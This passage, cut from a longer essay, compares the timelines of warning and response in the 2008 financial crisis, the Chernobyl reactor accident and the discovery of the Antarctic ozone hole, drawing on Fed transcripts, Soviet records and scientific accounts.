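The run later reached Wall Street's investment banks, which relied on very short loans called repurchase agreements, or repos, for which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. Lenders withdrew even though the collateral was worth more than the loans. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) explains that bankers had assumed this extra collateral would keep lenders from leaving, even in a crisis. On 13 March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns reported that its liquid assets had fallen by $15 billion, or 88%, and it needed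 an emergency loan the next day.

Institutions had years of warning as mortgage losses built up, but a firm had only days once lenders lost confidence in it. The bank runs of 2023 were even faster. An institution could use the years of mounting losses to prepare for a sudden loss of confidence, if it understood that one led to the other.

### Thirteen months of recognition

In March 2007 Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the subprime problem seemed "likely to be contained", according to a news report that Artepolítica reposted. On 7 August, two days before BNP Paribas froze its funds, the Fed committee that sets American interest rates wrote in its *FOMC statement* (2007) that it still expected moderate growth to continue.

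The committee held a conference call the morning after the freeze. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, shows that members understood the immediate problem well but saw little beyond it. The Fed had lent $24 billion the day before and another $19 billion that morning. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, joked, "I think markets are working fine. The quantities just happen to be zero." Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, saw no sign that the biggest and most diversified firms were short of funding, though he warned that this could change quickly.

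Bernanke ended the call by listing what the Fed might do if matters got worse. It could cut the rate on its emergency loans to banks, cut its main interest rate, or supply dollars to Europe through a swap line, an arrangement for central banks to exchange currencies. The Fed cut the emergency loan rate a week later, on 17 August, and announced the same day that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably". It cut the main rate on 18 September. It did not set up the swap lines until 12 December, four months after Bernanke first raised them.

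On 12 December the Fed also announced the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned 28-day loans to banks. Banks had been reluctant to use the Fed's ordinary emergency loans because a bank that asked for one looked desperate. Bernanke had worried about that stigma on the August call. According to the Federal Reserve's annual report, banks' fears about actual and potential credit losses had added to the pressure in the markets. But with the auctions, the Fed treated the problem as a shortage of cash. If banks had really lost money, a loan could keep them open but could not make up the loss.

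When Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, the Fed lent to it on 14 March and two days later helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which lent directly to investment banks for the first time in the crisis. Bear Stearns was a very clear warning before Lehman, because a large investment bank had collapsed within days and everyone could see that others borrowed in the same way.

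Conditions then seemed to improve. In June 2008 Dudley told the Federal Reserve's committee that markets had become more resilient to bad news. Lehman had just reported a much bigger loss than expected, but its lenders were being patient, and many of them cited the PDCF as a critical reason. This should have worried the committee more than it did. The lenders were patient because they expected the Fed to support Lehman, but officials took their patience as a sign that Lehman might not need that support.

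The committee also met on 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. Its chief forecaster, Dave Stockton, saw no significant change in the outlook and still expected growth to pick up gradually over the following year, according to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014). The committee left its main rate at 2%. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) says policymakers "hadn’t yet grasped the scope" of the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, the economy shrank at an annual rate of 8.3%, the sharpest fall in 50 years.

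The Fed had already cut its main rate by 2.25 percentage points in the first four months of 2008, and Bernanke told the September meeting that the country was probably already in recession. At the end of October, one Fed official was still warning the Fed's committee that without another half-point cut "we'll be behind again". On 1 December 2008 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private research organisation that dates American recessions, confirmed Bernanke's view by announcing that a recession had begun in December 2007. The announcement came about a year after the recession began and two months after the rescue act. The NBER deliberately waits for reliable data, so its announcements are not useful as early warnings.

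### Why officials misjudged it

Missing information explains only some of this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies, had been as optimistic as the Fed. As late as August 2007 its managers called the global outlook "very favorable", and in the summer of 2008 they said the worst news was over. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later reviewed the fund's reports and internal discussions to find out why it had been so optimistic.

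It found that people inside the fund had warned of much of what went wrong. In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference of central bankers how a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The fund put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme. Staff reviewers and board members also objected to a 2006 report that claimed financial innovation was making banks more resilient.

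The IMF Independent Evaluation Office did not think a lack of data was a core reason for the failure. It points out that IMF staff had no new data when they estimated in April 2008 that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. (Senior officials in several rich countries called the estimate alarmist.) The staff were mostly economists with similar training, who believed that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. Departments did not share what they knew. Some senior staff thought that strongly contrary views could "ruin one’s career", and many were reluctant to contradict the American and British authorities, who had more data and were among the fund's largest shareholders.

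These explanations rely heavily on interviews conducted after the crisis, when everyone had a reason to remember having doubts. The $1 trillion estimate is better evidence because it was made at the time, in April 2008. If the fund based it on information it already had, it could probably have produced a similar estimate earlier.

Fed officials also had a reason to hold back in moral hazard, the tendency of people who expect a rescue to take bigger risks. On the August 2007 call, Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, supported the emergency lending but asked what the Fed was getting in return from creditors who had behaved recklessly. Moral hazard is a real drawback of acting on false alarms, and it makes waiting more attractive. But it is also a reason to decide the terms of a rescue early, so that firms know what to expect, and the Fed had not done this by September 2008. American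 Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* quotes the transcript of what Bernanke told the committee the day after Lehman failed: "We don't have a set of criteria, we don't have fiscal backstops." He described himself as "decidedly confused and very muddled".

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded that it was avoidable, that policymakers were ill prepared for it, and that the government's inconsistent response added to the panic. The commission's six Democrats reached these conclusions and its four Republicans dissented, according to KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011). One dissent criticised the majority's explanation as too broad. We should be cautious about calling the crisis avoidable, since that depends on which cause one blames. The charge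 of inconsistency is easier to support, because within six months officials rescued Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG).

### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

By Friday 12 September Lehman had almost no cash left. The British bank Barclays nearly bought it that weekend, but British regulators insisted on a Barclays shareholder vote that would have taken a month or two to arrange. Lehman needed a loan by Monday morning and did not get one.

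Bernanke has said since October 2008 that the Fed had no legal way to save Lehman. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to firms other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Fed lawyers took this to mean that the Fed could not accept a significant risk of loss. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Lehman needed far more cash than its collateral would cover, and that saving it would have meant breaking the law.

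Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent years checking that claim against Lehman's accounts and the Fed's records, and he rejects it. He starts with an extreme case in which Lehman has to repay everything at once except its long-term debt. Lehman owed about $570 billion, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year, so it would have had to borrow $455 billion. Its assets were worth about $570 billion even at realistic prices, so its collateral would have exceeded the loan by 25%. Ball thinks the actual need was much smaller, and in 2016 he put it at $88 billion, against at least $131 billion of assets that the PDCF accepted as collateral. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball 2018) revised these figures to $84 billion and $114 billion.

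Ball also found no evidence that officials examined Lehman's collateral that weekend or discussed a legal obstacle. When Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, on 23 September, he said that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, and did not mention the law. The commission later asked him how large the shortfall in collateral had been, and he gave no figure. Fed officials refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the PDCF, but a week later they let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. Ball thinks the real decision-maker was Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, who had no legal authority over the Fed's loans but did not want to become known as "Mr. Bailout".

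Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* disputes Ball's conclusion, expressing doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball estimates Lehman's net worth at between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, so the doubt about solvency is reasonable. He replies that Section 13(3) did not then require borrowers to be solvent, and that prices in a panic understate what assets are worth. Lenders also normally discount collateral, and an average discount of just over 20% would use up the whole margin in Ball's extreme case.

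Ball seems to be right about what officials were thinking, because a legal barrier that nobody discussed at the time is unlikely to have stopped them. Whether the loan would have been safe is much harder to settle, because the answer depends on prices in a market that had stopped working. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said on 16 September that the Fed had no choice because the Treasury would not put money in, and also that it had taken "a calculated bet". He said the bet would look worse if investors began pulling out of money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts. That same day a large fund "broke the buck", meaning its shares fell below the dollar investors expected to get back, and by the next day other funds were under pressure.

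Officials had six months between the collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and that of Lehman in September to settle how they would handle another failing investment bank. If the Fed had the power to save one, its officials could have decided when to use it. If not, they and the Treasury could have asked Congress for that power before the weekend that Lehman ran out of cash, when it was far too late to ask.

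### Acting within hours

The Fed lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September 2008, a day after Lehman's bankruptcy. It could act that fast because Congress had given it emergency lending powers during the Depression. The Fed's records show that only five governors voted on emergency measures the weekend Lehman failed, before the Board took up AIG's problems. The Fed also needed no budget vote, because a central bank can create the money it lends.

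Swap lines show how a standing arrangement can speed up a crisis response. European banks had bought many dollar assets and needed dollars to fund them, but the ECB could not create dollars. With a swap line, the Fed sends the ECB dollars in exchange for euros, and the ECB lends those dollars to its own banks. The Fed already had this arrangement when Lehman failed, so it only had to expand it. According to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, Bernanke asked the committee on 16 September for temporary authority over the swap lines, preferably with no limit, so that he would have his "own bazooka". Two days later the Fed increased them by $180 billion.

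The Treasury also used a standing power. On 19 September it guaranteed money market funds with a fund that Congress had set up in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. The fund was not designed for this, but because it already existed, the Treasury did not need a vote in Congress. Congress disliked this use of the fund, and the rescue act prohibited the Treasury from repeating it.

The Fed could not replace money that banks had lost. Suppose a bank has assets worth $95 billion and debts of $100 billion. A loan lets it repay the creditors who leave first, but it remains $5 billion short. Someone has to put in new capital in return for shares, and risk losing it. Only Congress could authorise spending public money on that scale.

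### Eighteen days in Congress

On 19 September Paulson called for a government programme to buy troubled assets from financial firms. The Treasury's first draft of the law was three pages long, asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury used it. Many members of Congress objected to giving public money to the banks that had caused the crisis, and an election was five weeks away. On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by almost 9%. On 1 October the Senate passed a revised version that also raised the limit on deposit insurance to $250,000. The House passed it two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it the same afternoon.

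The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* shows that the committee met by telephone on the day of the failed vote and that Bernanke thanked members for meeting at short notice.

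## The Chernobyl accident

The emergency at the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, escalated in seconds, whereas an investment bank in 2008 had days to find help once its lenders lost confidence. At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nine seconds later instruments registered pressure rising around the core as fuel channels burst. Explosions tore the roof off the building, and the wreck burned and released radioactive material for about ten days.

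No committee could have met in time to prevent that. But engineers had known for years about the faults that made the explosion possible, and officials could still move people away from the radiation afterwards. The response to the faults should be measured in years before the explosion, and the evacuation in hours and days after it.

### Ten years of warnings

Chernobyl used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design in which water flows through the core to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so when more water boils, the reaction speeds up and boils still more. Other effects kept this feedback in check during normal operation, but not at low power with most of the control rods pulled out.

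The control rods also had a fault. Operators lowered them into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, but most had a length of graphite attached below, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. As a fully raised rod began to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there could speed up for a few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that this effect probably helped destroy the reactor, though nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

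The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad released radioactivity. In May 1976, a ministry commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The official cause was a badly made fuel channel, and nobody told operators at the other RBMK plants otherwise. In 1980, the institute that designed the reactor listed conditions that made it harder to control, including low power, a high flow of water and too few rods in the core. All three were present at Chernobyl on the night of the accident.

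Engineers measured the rod fault in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's fourth. The reactor's scientific managers called the effect extremely dangerous and expected further analysis to uncover other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the plants he would limit how many rods operators could raise fully, but he never imposed the limit. The limit would also have been too weak, since operators could have obeyed it with far fewer rods in the core than the existing rules required.

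According to the IAEA advisers, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, because the design documents treated an abrupt shutdown as unacceptable at a plant that supplied much of its region's electricity. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) summarises an official report that counted 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units during one five-year plan, 381 of them at RBMK stations. Among so many warnings, the rod fault could easily have seemed like another routine anomaly, but measurements had already confirmed this defect in the emergency system.

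Secrecy kept information about accidents from people who could have used it. Medvedev (1989), a nuclear engineer who had once worked at Chernobyl, recalled in *Chernobyl Notebook* that even inside the Soviet nuclear industry, only senior officials received full details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. He found it absurd to hide an accident that the whole world knew about.

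Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced the main repairs. Plants would keep more control rods in the core, stop raising them so far, and install extra absorbers. Engineers later cut the shutdown time from 18 seconds to 2.5. Some of these changes took years to install. But limiting how far operators raised the rods needed no new technology, and engineers had proposed it in 1983.

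### The last hour

The accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power cut. The plant was supposed to have that capability from the start, but the reactor had entered service in December 1983 without a successful test. Shortly after midnight on the day of the accident, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. The operators raised it to only 200 megawatts of heat and went ahead with the test, although the plan called for at least 700.

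By then the operators had pulled out most of the control rods. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the number at eight. The operators probably didn't know this. The computer that worked out the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and had become unreliable during the test. No one had told them that with too few rods in the core, the shutdown system could make things worse. The IAEA advisers still criticised them severely for changing the test on the spot. But once the power began to surge, the operators had effectively no warning time, and the only automatic protection was the faulty shutdown system.

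### Thirty-six hours in Pripyat

Firefighters were on duty beside the plant and started work without waiting for orders. Inside the building, staff replaced the explosive hydrogen in the generators and pumped oil out of the turbines to keep the fire from spreading to the other three reactors. In *First days of the Chernobyl accident*, Karpan, who was an engineer there, counts six firefighters and 24 other people at the plant who died as a result of that night's work. He says that at 03:40 the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov, told a colleague that this was a "general radiological accident", the highest level. Karpan admired Akimov and wrote long afterwards, so the time he gives may be too early. If it is right, someone at the plant recognised how serious the accident was within two and a half hours.

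The plant's managers did not spread news of the explosion. Karpan heard about it from a relative in Pripyat, the nearby town where most of the staff lived. He then found the head of the plant's nuclear safety department at home. Nobody had told him anything. When they reached the plant's bomb shelter, shortly after seven, Karpan found the director and chief engineer almost inert, and nobody could tell him exactly what had happened.

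The first reports to higher authorities were reassuring. The plant's director described the situation in Pripyat as normal in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (Bryukhanov 1986). A deputy energy minister told Moscow in *Urgent Report* (Makukhin 1986) that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town. But the core was no longer intact, and when Karpan walked around the building that morning, he saw that the water could not reach it.

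The early readings from Pripyat lent some support to the advice against evacuation. According to Bryukhanov's figures, radiation in the town fell from 4–14 microroentgens a second at three in the morning to 2–4 at seven. (The roentgen is an old unit of radiation exposure.) A Soviet scientist later defended the delay by arguing that the first cloud missed the town and people were safer indoors. But the town's future exposure depended on the state of the reactor, which was burning. By 28 April officials were reporting levels in Pripyat of 230 milliroentgens an hour or more, over four times the highest of the early readings. In Haasnoot and colleagues' terms, officials watched the indicator of damage (radiation in the town) while the driving force (the state of the reactor) got worse.

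Moscow did act quickly in one respect. That morning it formed a government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, which left for Chernobyl the same day. At about three in the afternoon the plant's photographer took the first pictures of the wrecked reactor from a helicopter. Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* reports from the Soviet files that at eight that evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered 1,125 buses in case it had to evacuate the town. The order was sensible because sending the buses home unused would have done little harm.

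The evacuation began the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, and residents had 50 minutes' notice (Plokhy, 2018, *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*). Buses and other official transport moved 27,500 people. Serdyuk reported at the time that about 20,000 more left separately (1986, *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation in the Region*).

In a secret letter to the party leadership, the journalist Vladimir Gubarev complained that the radiation in Pripyat had been obvious within an hour, but that there was no evacuation plan and local authorities were paralysed without orders from Moscow (National Security Archive, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2019). The wider evacuation took much longer. People were starting to leave the town of Chernobyl on 29 April, and by 11 June more than 90,000 had left the area. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2008), by the United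 Nations radiation committee UNSCEAR, puts the eventual number of evacuees at about 115,000.

### Instruments, soft reports and secrecy

Three things delayed the response, and all of them made the accident look smaller than it was. The simplest was that most of the working radiation meters at the plant could read no higher than 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. At that rate, a person would take nearly six days to receive a lethal dose. Later estimates for the worst parts of the building exceed 20,000 roentgens an hour, which would deliver a lethal dose within a couple of minutes.

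The meters went up to only 1,000 microroentgens a second (3.6 roentgens an hour), so a reading stuck at the top of the scale meant that the radiation was at least that high. Bryukhanov wrote that it was "up to 1000", which turned a minimum into a maximum, though he may have been repeating what his staff gave him. The instruments were only partly to blame, because the plant's civil defence chief had a military meter with a higher range. Karpan borrowed it that same morning and measured up to 50 roentgens an hour outside the reactor and up to 200 in the turbine hall.

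The low figure stayed in reports for days. On 1 May, *Report on Radiation Situation* (Produnov and Yeremin, 1986) still gave "up to 1000" for the disaster zone, or about 3.6 roentgens an hour. A day later, *Notice of Emergency Incident*, by the KGB officer Aksenov (1986), gave 100 roentgens an hour near the reactor, about 28 times as much. Some of the difference could come from where people measured, but anyone in Moscow comparing the two reports would have struggled to know which to believe.

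Softened reports misled the leadership as well as the public. On 28 April, prime minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" and that the truth emerged only after Shcherbina and the energy minister flew to the site. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), also record the party leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asking, "Don't we have planned measures?" *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, from the diary of Politburo member Vorotnikov (1986), records that the next day an official who had passed on the first reassuring report called the situation "catastrophic" and said the reactor was "practically destroyed".

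Deliberate secrecy seems to have mattered less in the first 36 hours than these reports did, because the officials who could order an evacuation were allowed to know the facts. It did much more to delay the facts from reaching everyone else, and it also damaged the evidence of harm. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold. Higginbotham found that on 21 May a deputy health minister ordered Ukrainian doctors to record exposed patients without acute radiation sickness as having a nervous complaint, with no mention of radiation. Later estimates of the harm, including the thyroid cancers, have had to work around records like these.

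### Detection in Sweden

Radioactive dust travelled 900 miles to Sweden in about a day, according to an essay by Brooke Lennox in Savranskaya's collection. On Monday 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation and found that their reactors were not the source. Swedish experts used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. The CIA learned of the accident from Sweden, more than two days after the explosion.

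Sweden asked Moscow through diplomatic channels and got no useful answer. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to go to the IAEA, according to *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened*. The state news agency, TASS, issued a brief notice that day, and the evening news repeated it.

The Politburo's minutes complicate this account because they do not mention Sweden. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and another official argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Ryzhkov already knew that the cloud had reached Vilnius. The leaders might therefore have announced something that day without Swedish pressure. But they had been silent for two days, and the head of the KGB had just told them that only a small circle knew. Whether they were responding to the Swedish inquiry or expecting one, they made the announcement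 when radiation they could not control had made silence pointless.

Even then they said little, and rumours spread. Police informants in Ukrainian cities heard people discussing 600 deaths. Abroad, relatives of Ukrainians passed on a figure of 15,000 casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled*. The Swedish authorities shared what they knew more openly, but they kept revising it and used confusing units, and many Swedes did not fully trust them.

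### What Vienna learned

Moscow could hide how Soviet control rods worked for much longer than it could hide the fallout, because foreign instruments, such as those in Sweden, could detect only the fallout.

Soviet experts identified the causes almost immediately. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific adviser, wrote to his director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the control rods and the core design. On 9 May the specialist wrote to the country's leaders. Energy ministry experts reached a similar conclusion at the end of the month. But the council that considered the causes in June, chaired by Aleksandrov himself, put the whole blame on the operators.

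On 3 July Shcherbina told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". Later that month the public explanation was "gross breaches" of the rules, as reported in Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*. A list of information to be kept secret, drawn up the same month, began with the true reasons for the accident.

The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, had visited Moscow on 9 May and obtained a promise of information. From 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists presented a long and, for the time, unusually frank technical account to foreign experts in Vienna. They admitted the dangerous feedback between steam and power but attributed the disaster to an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations. They left out the rod fault, and the IAEA's advisers, who had no independent evidence, found the explanation plausible. Western analysts worked out the fault from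 the data, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in 1987. The advisers did not publish their revised conclusions until November 1992.

### Two conventions in five months

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, IAEA member states adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to report an accident that could spread significant radiation to another country. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states can request and provide help in an emergency. By comparison, the World Health Organization's members took more than five years after the COVID-19 alarm to adopt the Pandemic Agreement.

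Governments could respond quickly partly because the IAEA already existed. The newsletter The Option Space points out that the agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and that the Soviet Union was a member. During the Cold War, it would have been hard for either side to get the other to attend a conference it had called. The IAEA's board decided on 21 May to hold the August review and wanted the recommendations before its September meetings, which gave governments a deadline.

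Nobody could reasonably dispute that the radiation came from Chernobyl and had crossed borders. The Soviet government's two-day silence also gave the negotiators a specific failure to correct, and even the Soviets had little reason to defend it.

Perhaps most important, the treaties required very little of states. No country had to change or close a reactor, meet a safety standard or admit inspectors. States must report an accident "forthwith", but there is no limit in hours, and the duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. A state asked for help must reply, but it can decline. The country where the accident happens also judges whether the release matters to its neighbours, much as the health regulations let a government decide when its 24 hours begin. If a plant director reported that everything was normal, as Chernobyl's did, that could delay notification just as it delayed the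 evacuation.

Governments adopted an IAEA action plan about six months after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. This was nearly as fast as their response in 1986, but the plan was not binding. The IAEA was still in place and the accident had drawn attention, but the task had probably changed. States already had a duty to notify one another, and Japan had not hidden the accident for days. The obvious next step was to bind countries to stricter rules for their own reactors, which would cost them money and reduce their control.

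### The intervals from warning to treaty

The first two rows of the table measure the time available to fix the reactor. The rest follow the emergency and the international response.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad accident, 30 November 1975 | Explosion, 26 April 1986 | 10 years 5 months |
| Measurement of the rod fault, late 1983 | Explosion | About 2 years 5 months |
| Shutdown button, 01:23:40 | Signal of burst fuel channels, 01:23:49 | 9 seconds |
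| Explosion | Akimov names the highest accident level, 03:40 | 2¼ hours |
| Akimov's judgement, 03:40 | Order to prepare buses, 20:00 | 16⅓ hours |
| Order to prepare buses | Evacuation of Pripyat begins, 27 April | About 17 hours |
| Explosion | Detection at Forsmark, 28 April | About 2 days |
| Detection at Forsmark | Soviet announcement | Same day |
| Soviet announcement, 28 April | Technical account in Vienna, 25 August | 119 days |
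| Technical account in Vienna | Adoption of the conventions, 26 September | 32 days |

The evacuation of Pripyat began about 36 hours after the explosion. Officials took roughly half of that time to order the buses and the other half to start using them. A truthful report at dawn could have led them to order the buses considerably sooner. The delay after that would have depended more on whether the town had an evacuation plan and whether anyone nearby had the authority to start it.

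## The ozone hole

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chemicals that people released at ground level began to thin it in the twentieth century, and since about 1980 much of the ozone over Antarctica has disappeared every spring. On 16 September 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limits those chemicals. It is often called the most successful environmental treaty, and some people propose it as a model for agreements on AI.

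The response to ozone depletion was also much slower than any in the previous three histories. Scientists published the first warning in June 1974, 13 years before the treaty, and announced the hole in May 1985, 28 months before the treaty. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the 1974 warning was good enough to act on.

### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as a safe fluid for refrigerators. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids as well. They are safe because they hardly react with anything, which also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

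Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone destruction is faster over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, explains that a ring of strong winter winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into ones that sunlight easily splits. When the Sun returns in August and September, the freed chlorine destroys the ozone within weeks.

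CFCs leave the atmosphere very slowly. If emissions stopped, the fraction remaining after t years would be about e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifetime of a molecule. Half the CFC-11, which has a lifetime of about 52 years, would remain after 36 years, and half the CFC-12, which has a lifetime of about a century, would remain after some 70 years. The amount in the air starts to fall only when emissions drop below the rate of removal. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the world would need to cut emissions by about 85% just to hold concentrations of the main CFCs steady, so a government that halved its emissions would only have slowed the rise.

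### Was 1974 a usable signal?

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air throughout a voyage to Antarctica, but he saw no hazard in it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), they calculated that CFCs could remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and would release enough chlorine in the stratosphere to destroy significant amounts of ozone.

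As manufacturers repeatedly pointed out, this was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. But for COVID-19 it seemed fair to judge a response by whether any government with the same information acted sooner, and on CFCs several did. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. The European Community did less, capping its production capacity in 1980 and asking for a 30% cut in aerosol use.

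CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or a pump. The American company S. C. Johnson had already given up CFCs in 1975. Banning them in spray cans would therefore cost little even if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong, so the threshold rule justified the bans before it was proven. Governments waited to act on refrigerators and foam, where CFCs were harder to replace.

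The case for waiting seemed stronger as estimates of the harm fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Companies had begun looking for substitutes in the 1970s, but they largely stopped around 1980 because they no longer expected regulations that would create a market for substitutes. Other uses of CFCs grew and began to offset the reduction in emissions from spray cans.

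Nobody had thought to include the reactions on polar clouds in the academy's calculations. Its estimates of ozone loss were falling while the hole was opening.

### Readings from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. Scientists express the amount overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre deep if compressed to standard surface conditions (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). October averages at Halley were around 300 units in the 1960s, fell steeply from the late 1970s, and were below 200 by 1984.

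The survey's scientists took several years to publish. They had a backlog of readings to process, and an old instrument was a more likely explanation for the low readings than a vanishing ozone layer. They also assumed NASA's satellites would have shown a real loss. They sent a replacement, which gave the same low readings, and a second British station farther north showed a smaller fall. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, published in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. They plotted the falling ozone against rising CFCs and suggested that chlorine was responsible, though the chemical mechanism they proposed was wrong in its details.

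A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented unusually low ozone readings from Syowa, another Antarctic station, at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. He had a single abnormal year to show, while the British had a record of almost three decades.

### What NASA's software did

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978. In the popular story, its software discarded the low values as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it went back to the raw data after reading the British paper.

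Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because nobody expected ozone to be that low, but it kept them. In 1984 the team noticed many flagged values across Antarctica from the previous October. They compared them with readings from the South Pole ground station, which had reported about 300 units. This gave them reason to doubt the satellite, but the ground readings turned out to be wrong. Bhartia submitted a summary of the findings to a conference before the British paper came out, and presented them in August 1985.

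NASA's scientists have a stake in this version, but the early conference submission supports it. If they are right, the software did roughly what a warning system should. The delay came from processing data months after the satellite collected it, and then from a faulty cross-check. The popular story is right that an expectation about plausible values slowed the discovery. Chernobyl's managers had meters that couldn't read high enough, whereas NASA's instrument measured the danger correctly but people there needed another year to believe it.

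Maps made from the satellite's data then showed that the ozone loss covered an area the size of a continent, which the British measurements could not show.

### What was ready by 1985

Diplomats had started work long before the ozone hole was discovered. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised an action plan on ozone in 1977 and opened treaty negotiations in January 1982. On 22 March 1985, eight weeks before the British paper appeared, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other governments to copy their aerosol bans, while the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity like its own.

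They did, however, ask UNEP to keep working on a protocol with binding limits, and authorised a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible. So the negotiating forum already existed when the 28 months began, and the final conference was tentatively scheduled.

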